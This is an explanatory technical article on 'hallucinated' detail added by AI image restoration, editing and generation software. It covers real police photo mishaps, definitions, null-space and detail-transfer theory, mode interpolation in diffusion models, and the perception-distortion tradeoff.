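# Unrequested content in AI-generated and AI-reconstructed images, and its safety consequences

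## What counts as unrequested content

Unrequested content is plausible detail in an output image that the input does not support and the user did not ask for. Researchers usually call it hallucination. Software that sharpens, restores, compresses, edits or generates images and video can introduce such content, such as a different face, a new logo, an extra building or a false lesion on a medical scan. Police, courts, doctors and military analysts treat pictures as a record of what was there, so an invented detail can mislead them even when nobody meant to deceive.

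In September 2026 police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph on Facebook of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. The guitar was a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but in the picture it carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*, the original photograph had looked "too blurry", so a staff member used AI to improve it, and the software added the logo. Police confirmed using AI and said that doing so went against their own processes.

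Four conditions, all present in the Auckland photograph, define unrequested content:

1. A viewer would read the content as a fact about the scene. A logo identifies the maker of an instrument and, with it, the likely price.
2. The input does not support the content. If the headstock was too blurred to read, nothing in the photograph pointed to Squier rather than Fender. Both names even have six letters.
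3. Nobody asked for the content. The member of staff wanted better focus.
4. The content looks plausible. Squier logos belong on bass guitars, and this one conflicted only with what people knew about the instrument from elsewhere.

A system's *prior* is what it has learned about how images usually look, which it uses to fill in whatever the input leaves open. Photographs of electric basses tend to show a maker's name on the headstock, so the system is likely to turn a smudge there into a name. The *ground truth* is the undamaged image or real scene against which someone can check an output. In the Auckland case, it was the bass itself. Researchers more often damage a good image themselves so that they have the original for comparison. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, for example, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 small photographs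 of faces, blurred them or masked out a square covering about a quarter of each, added noise, and compared the restored faces with the originals.

### Hard cases

A restored picture that is still blurred is inaccurate, but it adds nothing that a viewer could mistake for a fact. A person looking at a smudged headstock knows that the maker's name is missing. Jin and colleagues likewise hold that blurring, missing texture and small pixel errors reduce quality without necessarily counting as hallucination. *Hallucination Score* (2025), a paper on super-resolution (producing an image with more pixels and finer detail than the input), also defines hallucination so that a blurry enlargement can be poor in quality and still free of it.

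**A visibly garbled hand.** The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, promoted a vaccine for older people with a stock photograph that AI had altered. VOCM, a local radio station, quoted the premier as saying that the AI "created an additional finger". The finger was unsupported and unrequested, so whether it counts depends on whether the content must also look plausible. Jin and colleagues count such errors as hallucination but separate visible artefacts, which a viewer can often identify from the output alone, from details that look reasonable in isolation and can only be exposed by comparison with the ground truth. *DREAM*, a 2025 position paper on nuclear medicine imaging by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, uses a stricter definition that includes only realistic-looking content, and notes that other authors include implausible or dream-like material.

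A hand that everyone can see is wrong belongs at the edge of the subject because viewers can tell not to trust it. However, plausibility depends on who is looking and how carefully. The people who published the extra finger missed it. In 2025, a police department in Westbrook, Maine, posted an AI-altered photograph of seized drugs, and commenters spotted garbled lettering on the packets. The trade site Police1 reported that department leaders had assumed the lettering was real because drug packaging often carries gibberish. The sensible test is therefore whether the people who rely on a picture would accept the detail when looking as carefully as they normally do.

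*Hallucination Score* nearly reverses this condition. It rates added content as more hallucinatory the more a viewer would recognise it as anomalous, and it allows new texture that nobody would notice. This suits digital zoom on phones, one of the paper's intended uses, where the danger is that a distorted face will put off a customer. It is a weaker guide for evidence, where an unnoticed change can do the most damage. The paper also treats changes to the meaning of a scene as serious, so the Squier logo would probably still count.

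A deepfake video of a politician giving a speech that never took place is false, plausible and unsupported, but it is what the person who ordered it asked for. Deliberate fakes therefore fall outside the definition, although the same software may produce them. A single picture can contain both requested and unrequested changes. Putman's *Ark. sheriff’s office acknowledges AI edits to drug bust social media photo* describes a sheriff's office in Arkansas that used AI to make a patrol room look cleaner. The tool removed debris from the top of a file cabinet, as intended, but it also made unwanted, visible changes to the evidence laid out on a table.

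Requests are harder to interpret when a system generates a picture from words alone, because the user expects it to supply almost everything. If the prompt is "a street in the rain", the system can invent any number of windows, but it has less freedom to invent when the prompt names a real place. In a clip of the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland, OpenAI's video model Sora added a second track to a single-track railway. A viewer who did not know the line could easily believe the second track was real.

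**An object silently removed.** In the Westbrook case, an officer had asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to the photograph, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The resulting picture had the badge, but it also obscured or omitted some of the seized items, Police1 reported. When software removes an object, it has to put something in its place. Clean countertop, for example, is a plausible depiction of the scene, but the input contradicts it. Removals therefore meet all four conditions.

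Xia and colleagues found that some medical studies use "hallucination" only for added tissue, while others also use it for removed tissue. They recommend a definition that excludes cases where software replaces a real lesion with normal-looking tissue, which they class as general errors. They wanted a narrow term for the small false abnormalities they consider typical of their field. A broader term suits safety questions better, because a patient whose tumour is missing from the scan may be in more danger than one whose scan shows a false one.

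### A guess that happens to be right

If the software in Auckland had put a Fender logo on the blurred headstock, the picture would have matched the instrument, and probably nobody would have complained. Whether the logo would still be a hallucination depends on the author's standard.

Several definitions compare the output with the ground truth. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible structures that are absent from the ground truth, so a correct Fender logo would not count as one. It would not count under the *DREAM* definition either, which requires content to be factually false when compared with a reference scan. *Hallucination Score* describes earlier work that instead equates hallucination with uncertainty, meaning the range of answers that remain possible given the input. By that measure, a restored logo is suspect whether or not it is correct.

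Some definitions combine the two standards. *Hallucination Score* first checks whether the new content could plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input, and rejects it if not. It then compares the remaining content with the ground truth. The paper also cites a definition that uses neither standard and depends only on whether content falls outside the range of the system's training data. An extra finger would fail this test, but the false Squier logo would pass because that logo is common in photographs of basses.

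The input is the better standard for anyone who relies on a picture as evidence. If the blur hides every difference between a Fender and a Squier, the software has the same information in both cases and will favour the same logo. The logo then reflects what is common in the training photographs and, even when it is correct, gives no evidence about this particular bass. The input is also the more practical standard, because people enhance a picture when they lack a better one, so they usually have no ground truth to consult.

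The input standard is also difficult to apply because support comes in degrees. A blurred word may keep its length and colour but lose its letters. Every system that sharpens an image beyond its input uses a prior, so a rule against all unsupported detail would count every restored leaf and skin pore as unrequested content. The definition avoids this by including only content that a viewer would read as a fact about the scene, but this requires a judgement about which details matter. The pattern of bark on a tree is irrelevant in a holiday photograph but may be important to a botanist.

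*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) is a mathematical study of how well anyone can recover a scene from incomplete data. It accepts that what counts as a hallucination depends on the image's purpose, and calls the notion "inherently ambiguous". It notes that a feature unfit for exact measurement may still help a doctor reach a diagnosis. Experts also disagree about individual images. Kim and colleagues had two specialists mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images. The specialists' agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues treat 0.60 as the accepted minimum. Two annotators are a very small panel, but the result suggests that published counts of hallucinations depend heavily on who did the counting.

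"Not supported" also covers two situations that call for different checks. In the first, the output contradicts the input. The original Westbrook photograph showed packets with English text, and the altered version showed nonsense text. Anyone who has kept the original can find such an error by comparing the two. In the second, the input neither confirms nor rules out the added content. On the available account, this happened in Auckland, where comparing the output with the blurred original would not have shown whether the added logo was correct. Kim and colleagues call these *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations, and they note that finding the extrinsic kind requires ground truth or knowledge of the subject.

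A study that compares outputs with the ground truth counts only the wrong guesses, so it will generally understate how much of a picture came from the system's prior. A system can score well on familiar subjects, where its prior is usually right, and much worse on unusual ones.

### The systems involved

Most cases of unrequested content come from five kinds of system, which differ in the input they receive and therefore in how much of the image they have to supply.

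| System | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to minimise average error | A degraded picture | One cleaned or enlarged picture, often soft where the input is unclear |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | A degraded picture, or random numbers when it generates from nothing | One sharp picture |
| Diffusion model | Random noise, with a degraded picture or a text description as a guide | One of many possible sharp pictures |
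| Instruction-based editor | A picture and a written request | A new version of the whole picture |
| Learned codec | A full picture when compressing, and only the compressed file when decompressing | A rebuilt picture |

Developers train the simplest restoration networks on pairs of pictures, one degraded and one original, and penalise every difference between the output and the original. If a smudge could equally be "Fender" or "Squier", the output with the lowest expected penalty is a mixture of the two, which looks like another smudge. *Hallucination Score* calls this "regression to the mean". The blurry output is disappointing to look at, but it at least shows the viewer where information is missing.

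A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The discriminator can easily reject a smudged logo when the logos in real photographs are crisp, so training pushes the generator towards a single sharp version even where the input allows several.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. One common method of restoring a photograph with them starts from pure noise and works towards a clean picture in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards what photographs usually look like and also corrects it towards the input. Jin and colleagues argue that the first part of the step can introduce unsupported detail before the correction takes effect. In one of their examples, an existing method restored a blurred face and added part of a pair of glasses. Because the process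 begins with random noise, a second run on the same input can produce different details.

Some diffusion systems extract descriptive tags from the small picture and use them to guide the enlargement. This adds another source of error, because a wrong tag may produce the wrong object. *Hallucination Score* shows an output from one such system, SeeSR, in which feathers appear on a stone.

Instruction-based editors, such as the image tool in ChatGPT, take a picture and a request in ordinary language. When an editor redraws the whole picture, it can change parts the user did not mention. Users may expect it to change only the part they mention. Police officers in Westbrook did not know that ChatGPT had edited their entire image, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025).

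A codec is a pair of programs, one that compresses a picture for storage or transmission and one that rebuilds it. In a learned codec, both programs are neural networks. The rebuilding network receives only the compressed file, so it uses its prior to fill in whatever the compression discarded. Any new content is unrequested because the user asked only for the picture to be delivered unchanged.

In the Auckland account, a member of staff used AI on a blurry photograph. The tool could have been a restoration model or an instruction-based editor, but the classification under the definition is the same either way.

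### False text about images

"Hallucination" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Since around 2000, computer vision researchers have used "face hallucination" for the goal of producing a detailed face from a low-resolution one. Today most people know the word from chatbots that state falsehoods. Some computer scientists object to the word altogether because they think it attributes perception to software.

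The chatbot sense also occurs in work on images. A vision-language model writes text about a picture, and the text can be wrong. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4V, which reported fluid around the lungs on normal chest X-rays. Such errors can harm patients, but they leave the X-ray intact, so a radiologist can look at it and reject the report. Unrequested content alters the X-ray itself, and a radiologist who receives only the altered version has nothing to check it against.

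Xia and colleagues explain that language researchers distinguish *factual* hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge about the world, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the model's input or instructions. This distinction corresponds closely to the choice between judging an image against the ground truth and judging it against the input. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the source document is unfaithful but not false, and the same is true of an image in which a model restores, by luck, the Fender logo to a blurred Fender.

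## Why the input leaves room for invention

A camera or scanner records less than the scene contains, and software that rebuilds the picture has to supply the rest. Researchers write the recording step as an equation:

*y* = *Hx* + noise

Here *x* is the true image as a list of pixel values, *y* is the list of numbers the instrument recorded, and *H* is the table of weights that converts *x* into *y*. When a phone saves a small version of a photograph, *H* averages neighbouring pixels. When a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner skips measurements to save time, *H* breaks the image into coarse and fine wave patterns, called spatial frequencies, and keeps only those the scanner measured. Restoration software has to work backwards from *y* to *x*, a task known as an inverse problem.

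The *null space* of *H* is the set of all differences *v* between images for which *Hv* = 0. Adding such a *v* to an image can change what the image shows without changing the measurements the instrument would record.

### Four pixels and one number

Suppose a camera records only the average of a 2×2 block of pixels, and that average is 100. The block could be a flat grey surface, with pixel values (100, 100, 100, 100) read left to right and top to bottom. It could also have a dark left column and a bright right one (40, 160, 40, 160), or the reverse (160, 40, 160, 40). The flat block and the dark-left block differ by (−60, 60, −60, 60), which averages zero, so the difference lies in the null space and the camera cannot register it.

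If each pixel takes a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, about 8.75 million different four-pixel blocks average exactly 100. If noise could have shifted the recorded average by 1, blocks that average 99 or 101 also fit. When software doubles a photograph's width and height, this ambiguity arises at every original pixel.

The camera measured only one number for these four pixels, so the choice between a flat block and an edge depends on the prior. A system that learned from pictures of plaster walls will tend towards the flat block, and one that learned from printed text will tend towards an edge. Neighbouring blocks help, since an edge that runs through the block above probably continues into this one, but that inference also relies on knowledge about how images usually look.

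### Why a consistent output can be false

One safeguard is to degrade the output again in the same way and compare the result with the input. If the two match to within the noise, the output has *data consistency*. The block (120, 120, 120, 120) fails this check because its average is 120, not 100, so anyone can reject it without seeing the scene. All three blocks in the example pass. If the scene contained (40, 160, 40, 160) and the software returned the mirror image, the check would find no discrepancy, although every pixel would be wrong by 120.

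Failing the check is therefore good evidence of an error if *H* describes the instrument correctly, but passing it gives no information about the null space. Jin and colleagues likewise note that a small residual, the difference between the degraded output and the input, does not establish that the visible details are true. The check is even weaker for a photograph of unknown history, because nobody can repeat a blur exactly without knowing what caused it.

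Some developers build consistency into the system. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a two-step design: a fixed formula turns the measurements into an initial image, then a neural network makes changes only within the null space. In the 2×2 example, the formula would return the flat block. The network could add (−60, 60, −60, 60) to it but could not move the average away from 100. This design prevents outputs that contradict the input, but the measurements cannot confirm or refute anything the network adds. The paper describes consistent hallucinations as "to some extent, unavoidable".

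### Splitting an image into measured and null parts

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses the null space to separate errors caused by the prior from errors with other causes. The method splits any image into a measured part, which the recording determines, and a null part, which the recording does not determine. The two parts add up to the image. The block (40, 160, 40, 160), for example, has a measured part (100, 100, 100, 100) and a null part (−60, 60, −60, 60).

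Some patterns do reach the recording, but so faintly that a little noise would swamp any attempt to recover them. Bhadra and colleagues set a limit on how much a reconstruction may amplify noise, and assign every pattern whose recovery would exceed it to the null part. They call this enlarged null part the generalised null space.

They then define two hallucination maps, each of which gives a value for every pixel:

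- The *measurement-space map* takes the measured part of the output and subtracts the image that a simple formula, the truncated pseudoinverse, recovers from the recording without any prior.
- The *null-space map* takes the null part of the output and subtracts the null part of the true image. It counts only pixels where the output's null part is not zero.

Suppose the true block is (40, 160, 40, 160) and the software returns (170, 50, 170, 50). The output averages 110 and the recording was 100, so the measurement-space map is (10, 10, 10, 10). The output's null part is (60, −60, 60, −60) and the true block's is (−60, 60, −60, 60), so the null-space map is (120, −120, 120, −120). A conventional error map would show only the sum of these two maps.

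If the software had returned the flat block, both maps would be blank even though every pixel would be wrong by 60, so blur alone is not hallucination under this definition either.

Anyone who has the recording and knows *H* can compute the measurement-space map, but the null-space map requires the ground truth, because the recording contains nothing to compare the output's null part with. Researchers can compute the null-space map in a simulation or by discarding some of the data from a complete scan. A hospital that skipped the measurements to save time cannot compute it for its patient.

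#### What happened outside the training data

Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on simulated brain scans. They kept a third of the spatial frequencies in each scan, added noise, and rebuilt the images with three methods. They trained the first, a common type of image-processing neural network called a U-Net, on 2,500 scans of adult brains. The other two used no training scans. Total variation favours images with few abrupt changes in brightness, and deep image prior fits an untrained network to the data from the single scan being rebuilt.

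The test images were 69 scans similar to the training data and 69 from a study of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. Bhadra and colleagues processed each null-space map to keep only sizeable, coherent structures, then used structural similarity, on which 1 means identical, to measure how well each reconstruction matched the true image in those regions.

| Method | Median similarity, adult scans | Median similarity, children's scans |
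|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adult scans | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The learned prior was clearly the best of the three methods on adult brains. Its advantage disappeared on the children's scans, and in one example the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not.

The experiment cannot isolate the cause of the decline, because the children's scans differed from the training data in age, anatomy and scanner. The simulated scanner was also deliberately simple. But the maps did separate errors by cause. The added noise produced one false structure in the output of all three methods. This structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, because no prior had produced it.

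### When software must put a detail in the wrong place

The 2×2 block suggests that some errors are unavoidable whatever software a developer chooses. Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. Their results apply to any *decoder*, meaning any method that turns measurements into one or more images, including neural networks, diffusion models and older formulas.

The proof relies on a set of realistic images, which in practice usually means a large collection of examples. For any recording, the *feasible set* contains every realistic image that could have produced that recording, given the noise. Its *diameter* is the distance between the two most different images in it. In the 2×2 example, if only the two blocks with edges are realistic and distance is the average difference per pixel, the feasible set for a recording of 100 has two members and a diameter of 120.

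The results depend on four main assumptions:

1. The noise adds to the measurements and never exceeds a known limit, ε.
2. The decoder's outputs are realistic, meaning that they belong to the set of realistic images.
3. The decoder is consistent: degrading its output gives back the input to within ε. (One version of the final result replaces this with a condition on stability.)
4. The chosen measure of distance registers the details that matter. An average over a whole scan can hide a small lesion, so the experiments measured distance within a selected region.

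Iagaru and colleagues call the error *detail transfer*. It can occur if a scene *x* lacks a detail *d*, such as a cyst, and *x* + *d* is also a realistic image. A decoder transfers the detail if it receives measurements of *x* and returns an image close to *x* + *d*. The detail can also be an absence, in which case the decoder removes something real.

They first show that a consistent decoder can transfer only details that barely change the instrument's measurements. The recording lies within ε of what *x* would produce without noise. Because the decoder is consistent, it also lies within ε of what *x* + *d* would produce. The two noiseless recordings can therefore differ by at most 2ε. A detail with a larger effect on the measurements would fail the consistency check.

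The noisy recordings of *x* and *x* + *d* overlap, so some recordings could have come from either. If the decoder reliably reconstructs *x* + *d* from those recordings, it will also return *x* + *d* when the scene was *x*. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent decoder transfers the detail if and only if it is too accurate on the image that contains it. "Too accurate" means that its error stays within a bound no larger than half the size of the detail, and that it reproduces the image exactly for at least one of the recordings. In the 2×2 example, a system that always restores dark-left edges perfectly must get every dark-right edge wrong.

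A tester can use this condition without knowing the true scene behind a doubtful output. The tester only needs to find one image that the decoder reconstructs well, and a second realistic image that lacks the detail but produces nearly the same measurements.

The error is inevitable when a consistent decoder's outputs for a recording vary too little. If the recording's feasible set has a diameter above zero, then for any size smaller than half that diameter, a consistent decoder whose outputs all lie within that size of one another will transfer a detail of that size for at least one scene in the set. The same holds for a decoder that is too stable, meaning that its output barely changes when noise alters the recording. Developers often add noise during training to make networks more stable, but Iagaru and colleagues conclude that this does not protect against hallucination.

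The proof shows that some possible scene would mislead the decoder, but not how likely that scene is. A decoder can avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the assumptions. It can return the flat grey block, which is not realistic in this example and is wrong by 60 either way. It can also return both edges so that the user can see they disagree, although a user who looks at only one can still be misled. The remaining remedy is to take more measurements, which shrinks the feasible set.

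#### Computing the bounds

No decoder can have a worst error smaller than half the diameter of the feasible set. If two images in the set are 120 apart, any single answer is at least 60 from one of them. If a decoder is consistent and its outputs are realistic, a transferred detail can be no larger than the full diameter.

Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter by degrading every image in a collection, keeping those whose degraded versions match the recording to within the noise, and finding the two that differ most. A finite collection usually misses some possibilities, so the estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the collection grows. Half the estimate is a safe lower limit on the worst error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper limit because the collection may be missing a larger detail.

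#### Tests on digits, brain scans and satellite images

The simplest test used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Iagaru and colleagues shrank the digits and trained three networks to enlarge them, one without noise and two with increasing amounts. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had identical small versions, so every feasible set had a diameter of zero. That network produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, and it correctly restored the digits 1, 3 and 4 even though they were missing from the training data. The network with moderate noise produced some hallucinations, and the one with the most noise produced them more often. In one example, a 4 became a 9.

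The digit results support the theory that ambiguity drives invention, since the network handled unfamiliar digits as long as the input distinguished them. The digits missing from training may still have influenced which errors the noisy networks made, because a network that never trained on a 4 could be expected to produce a 9 instead.

In the brain-scan test, Iagaru and colleagues could not use their automatic search on fastMRI, a public collection of scans. The search needs at least two different images whose measurements differ by no more than noise. They simulated scans eight times faster than normal, using more than 16,500 slices, and examined the closest pairs. None met the condition, because the differences in the measurements corresponded to real anatomical details, which a trained U-Net could recover.

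The failure shows that the collection was too sparse for the method, not that fast scans are unambiguous. The researchers went on to construct ambiguous pairs by hand. They took a detail from one scan, removed the portion that would show up in the measurements, and blended the rest into another scan. In this way they added and removed blood vessels and added a cyst. The altered scans looked realistic and produced almost the same measurements as the originals, and the U-Net's reconstructions did not show the changes. If a patient's brain had really contained the cyst, the reconstruction would have omitted it.

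Much of a larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, did register in the measurements, and removing that part left a remainder that no longer resembled the original. A decoder whose output must match the measurements therefore could not have invented that mass in the chosen scan. The null space limits which false findings are possible, and the limits depend on the scanner's settings and the detail in question.

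In a numerical test, the team replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 after excluding unsuitable cases. The U-Net's worst errors were of the same order of magnitude as the lower limit but rarely reached it. Some errors exceeded the estimated diameter, which can happen when the feasible set contains only two known images.

The automatic search did work on Sentinel-2 satellite images, where the task was to turn pixels covering 10 metres of ground into pixels covering 2.5 metres. With only 179 pairs of full images, matches were very unlikely, so Iagaru and colleagues cut the images into more than 160,000 small patches. A diffusion model's worst errors were close to the lower limit, which suggests that it returned blurred compromises near the middle of the feasible set. The next section explains how choosing a sharp answer instead reduces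 accuracy.

Geometry guarantees part of this agreement. The researchers measured the worst error against the two most different candidates, and that error can never be less than half the distance between them. The informative result is how close the errors came to this limit. Cutting the images into patches also discards context. For one patch of forest, the search returned farmland as an alternative, which fit the measurements but was improbable given the surrounding trees.

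### Blends that exist in no photograph

Diffusion models also produce impossible pictures when they have no input image, so ambiguous input cannot explain every invention. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) traces one such failure to the way these models learn, and defines a hallucination as an output with practically no chance of occurring in the real data.

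A *mode* is a cluster of similar examples in the data. *Mode interpolation* occurs when a model produces something that lies between two clusters and belongs to neither. Aithal and colleagues demonstrated this with a training set of 50,000 single numbers, drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it would essentially never occur in the training data. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and generated 100 million new ones from it.

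Most of the numbers fell near 1, 2 or 3, but some fell in between. These intermediate values became rarer when the researchers used more training examples or more sampling steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer values appeared in the widened gap. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a grid, the model blended only nearest-neighbour clusters.

Aithal and colleagues attribute the blends to the *score function*, which a diffusion model learns during training and follows when it removes noise. At any point, the score gives the direction in which the data become more probable, and how steeply. Between clusters at 1 and 2, the correct score changes abruptly, pushing a value of 1.49 down towards 1 and a value of 1.51 up towards 2. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the trained model learned a gradual change instead. Values near the middle were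 pushed only weakly, and some stayed there. When the researchers substituted the correct score for the learned one, the in-between values disappeared.

They then looked for the same effect in pictures. Each image in one training set contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, yet about 5 per cent of the model's outputs repeated a shape. A model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers. The evidence from hands is weaker, because nobody knows the correct score for such photographs and the researchers could not repeat the decisive substitution. Mode interpolation would predict extra fingers, but other causes could also produce them.

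The same work found that, near the end of generation, the model's estimate of the finished image kept changing for hallucinated outputs but settled for normal ones. A filter based on this difference removed about 95 per cent of hallucinations in the artificial data sets while keeping at least 95 per cent of the good outputs. For images of hands, it removed 80 per cent of hallucinations and kept 81 per cent of good outputs.

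#### Support for the smoothing explanation

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, repeated the one-dimensional experiment and controlled the smoothness directly. They made the learned score smoother, either by restricting the network's weights or by giving it fewer training examples, and in both cases more values fell between the clusters. They also derived a minimum for the probability density that the model assigns to a point outside the real data:

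density ≥ *C* · exp(−*S*δ − *L*δ²/2)

In this formula, δ is the distance from the point to the nearest region of real data, and *C* is the lowest density on the edge of that region. *S* is the greatest strength of the score, and *L* is the greatest rate at which the score can change. The minimum density is always above zero, and it is higher when the score is smoother, because a smoother score has a smaller *L*. The formula also fits the earlier finding that wider gaps contain fewer blends. It does not predict how often a particular model will hallucinate, because the actual density may be far above the minimum.

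Bhosale and colleagues then changed the training process to discourage smoothness, which reduced hallucinations by up to about a quarter. The improvement supports their explanation, but most hallucinations remained. Their evidence from realistic images is only moderate, because the error in the learned score accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in hallucinations on the hands data. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a related remedy, sharpening the score between clusters.

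Sharpening may also suppress useful new images. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studied the same smoothing as a source of creativity. In the simplest case, the training examples lie along a straight line, and a smoothed score leads the model to produce new points between them on that line. If the whole line represents valid images, these blends are what a user wants from a generator. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every interpolation is a hallucination, and that researchers had observed interpolation in generative models before 2024. Smoothness alone does not distinguish a blend of two lighting conditions, which may be a perfectly good photograph, from a blend of a five-fingered hand and a differently posed one, which may have six fingers.

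#### Is smoothing the only cause?

Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, dispute the claim that smoothing alone is responsible. They compared two common ways of running the same trained diffusion model. DDPM adds a little new noise at every step, whereas DDIM adds none and can therefore finish in fewer steps. When they generated 100,000 samples from a model of 25 clusters, DDIM produced many more points between clusters than DDPM did.

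Ashiq and colleagues' mathematical analysis gives a reason why DDIM hallucinates more often than DDPM. Late in the process, a sample moves towards the line between its two nearest clusters and then along it. Near the midpoint, the pushes towards the two clusters almost cancel, and a DDIM sample can get stuck. The random noise in DDPM can knock a sample out of this region. Ashiq and colleagues show that DDIM samples can get stuck even when the score is exactly right, with no smoothing. They also rule out DDIM's skipping of steps as the explanation, since the gap persisted when both methods used the same steps. Adding a few noisy steps once a DDIM sample had reached the midpoint region lowered the hallucination rate.

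This finding can be reconciled with the earlier experiment, in which the correct score eliminated blends. Ashiq and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, both methods produce the same overall distribution when the score is exact. Very few DDIM samples should then end up in the trap, because the real data contain almost nothing there. The frequent failures in the 25-cluster comparison came from a trained network with an imperfect score. Most likely, errors in the learned score leave more samples near the midpoint, and the sampling method determines how many escape.

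A rival explanation for errors in pictures of text is that diffusion models have a "local generation bias", meaning that they generate each part of an image with too little dependence on the whole. Ashiq and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lu and colleagues that found this bias. A model with it could produce convincing letters that don't form a word, which would be consistent with the garbled lettering on the drug packets in Westbrook. Bhosale and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only images containing text, so it may not extend to hands or faces.

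## Why realistic output can be less accurate

When an input fits several different images, restoration software can return either a blurred compromise between them or one sharp candidate. The sharp candidate looks better but is, on average, further from the true image.

The 2×2 block from the previous section shows the cost. The camera recorded an average of 100, and the true block is dark on the left (40, 160, 40, 160) or dark on the right (160, 40, 160, 40). Suppose the two patterns are equally likely. Mean squared error, the most common measure of accuracy, squares the error at each pixel and takes the average:

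- Flat grey is wrong by 60 at every pixel whichever pattern is true, so its mean squared error is 60², or 3,600.
- A pattern picked at random is exactly right half the time and wrong by 120 at every pixel the other half, so its mean squared error is half of 120², or 7,200.

The random pick has exactly twice the error of flat grey, but it always looks like a real block, which flat grey never does. *Posterior sampling* means picking one image at random from those compatible with the input, in proportion to their probability. Many diffusion-based restoration methods attempt this.

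### Accuracy and realism as separate measurements

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) distinguishes two ways to judge restoration software. *Distortion* is the difference between an output and the ground truth, averaged over many images. *Perceptual quality* is how closely outputs resemble real images, whether or not they match the actual scene.

To make perceptual quality measurable, they imagine an ideal observer who sees one picture at a time and has to decide whether it is a real photograph or the software's output. The observer's best possible success rate is

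success rate = ½ + ½ · *TV*

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if outputs and real images have identical statistics and 1 if they never overlap. In the block example, the observer always recognises flat grey, because no real block looks like that. Against random picks the observer does no better than a coin toss. If the software always returned the dark-left pattern, every output would look convincing on its own, but the observer would still succeed 75 per cent of the time by treating every dark-right block as real and every dark-left block as output.

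Output can have perfect perceptual quality without being at all accurate. Blau and Michaeli point out that software could achieve this by ignoring the input and returning unrelated photographs at random.

### The tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli prove that as the permitted distortion falls, the best attainable perceptual quality can only stay the same or get worse. The tradeoff is steepest at the extremes, where making a very accurate system slightly more accurate requires giving up a lot of realism, and the same is true in reverse for a very realistic system. The proof covers every measure of distortion, so a better measure cannot eliminate the tradeoff, although the tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that respond to the meaning of a picture.

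The theorem forces a trade-off only on the best possible systems, so a mediocre one can still become both more accurate and more realistic. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution programs that enlarged photographs four times in each direction. None combined low distortion with high perceptual quality, and among those closest to the theorem's limit, the more realistic programs were less accurate. These programs are now old, and newer ones may come closer to the limit but cannot cross it.

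In another experiment, they trained a GAN to clean up noisy images of handwritten digits and varied how much weight the training gave to realism. As the weight increased, the outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

### How much accuracy realism costs

The block doubles its error to become realistic, which is the worst case. Blau and Michaeli prove that posterior sampling always has exactly twice the minimum mean squared error, so no system needs to exceed that factor to reach perfect perceptual quality. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the full curve:

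*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)²

*D*\* is the lowest possible mean squared error. *P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the collection of outputs and the collection of real images, which is roughly the smallest typical change per pixel that would turn one collection into the other. A *P* of 0 means perfect realism, and *P*\* is the value of *P* for the most accurate system. Once *P* exceeds *P*\*, the error stays at *D*\*.

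For the block, *D*\* is 3,600 and *P*\* is 60, so perfect realism gives an error of 3,600 + 60² = 7,200. Halfway to perfect realism, at *P* = 30, the error is only 4,500. Software can reach this midpoint by averaging flat grey with a randomly picked pattern, which gives a half-strength edge such as (70, 130, 70, 130).

Freirich and colleagues also show that posterior sampling often loses more accuracy than perfect realism requires. It is the most accurate way to achieve perfect realism when the input fully determines some features and contains no information about the rest. The block is such a case, because the recording determines the average but contains no information about the pattern. The researchers expect most practical inputs to contain partial information instead.

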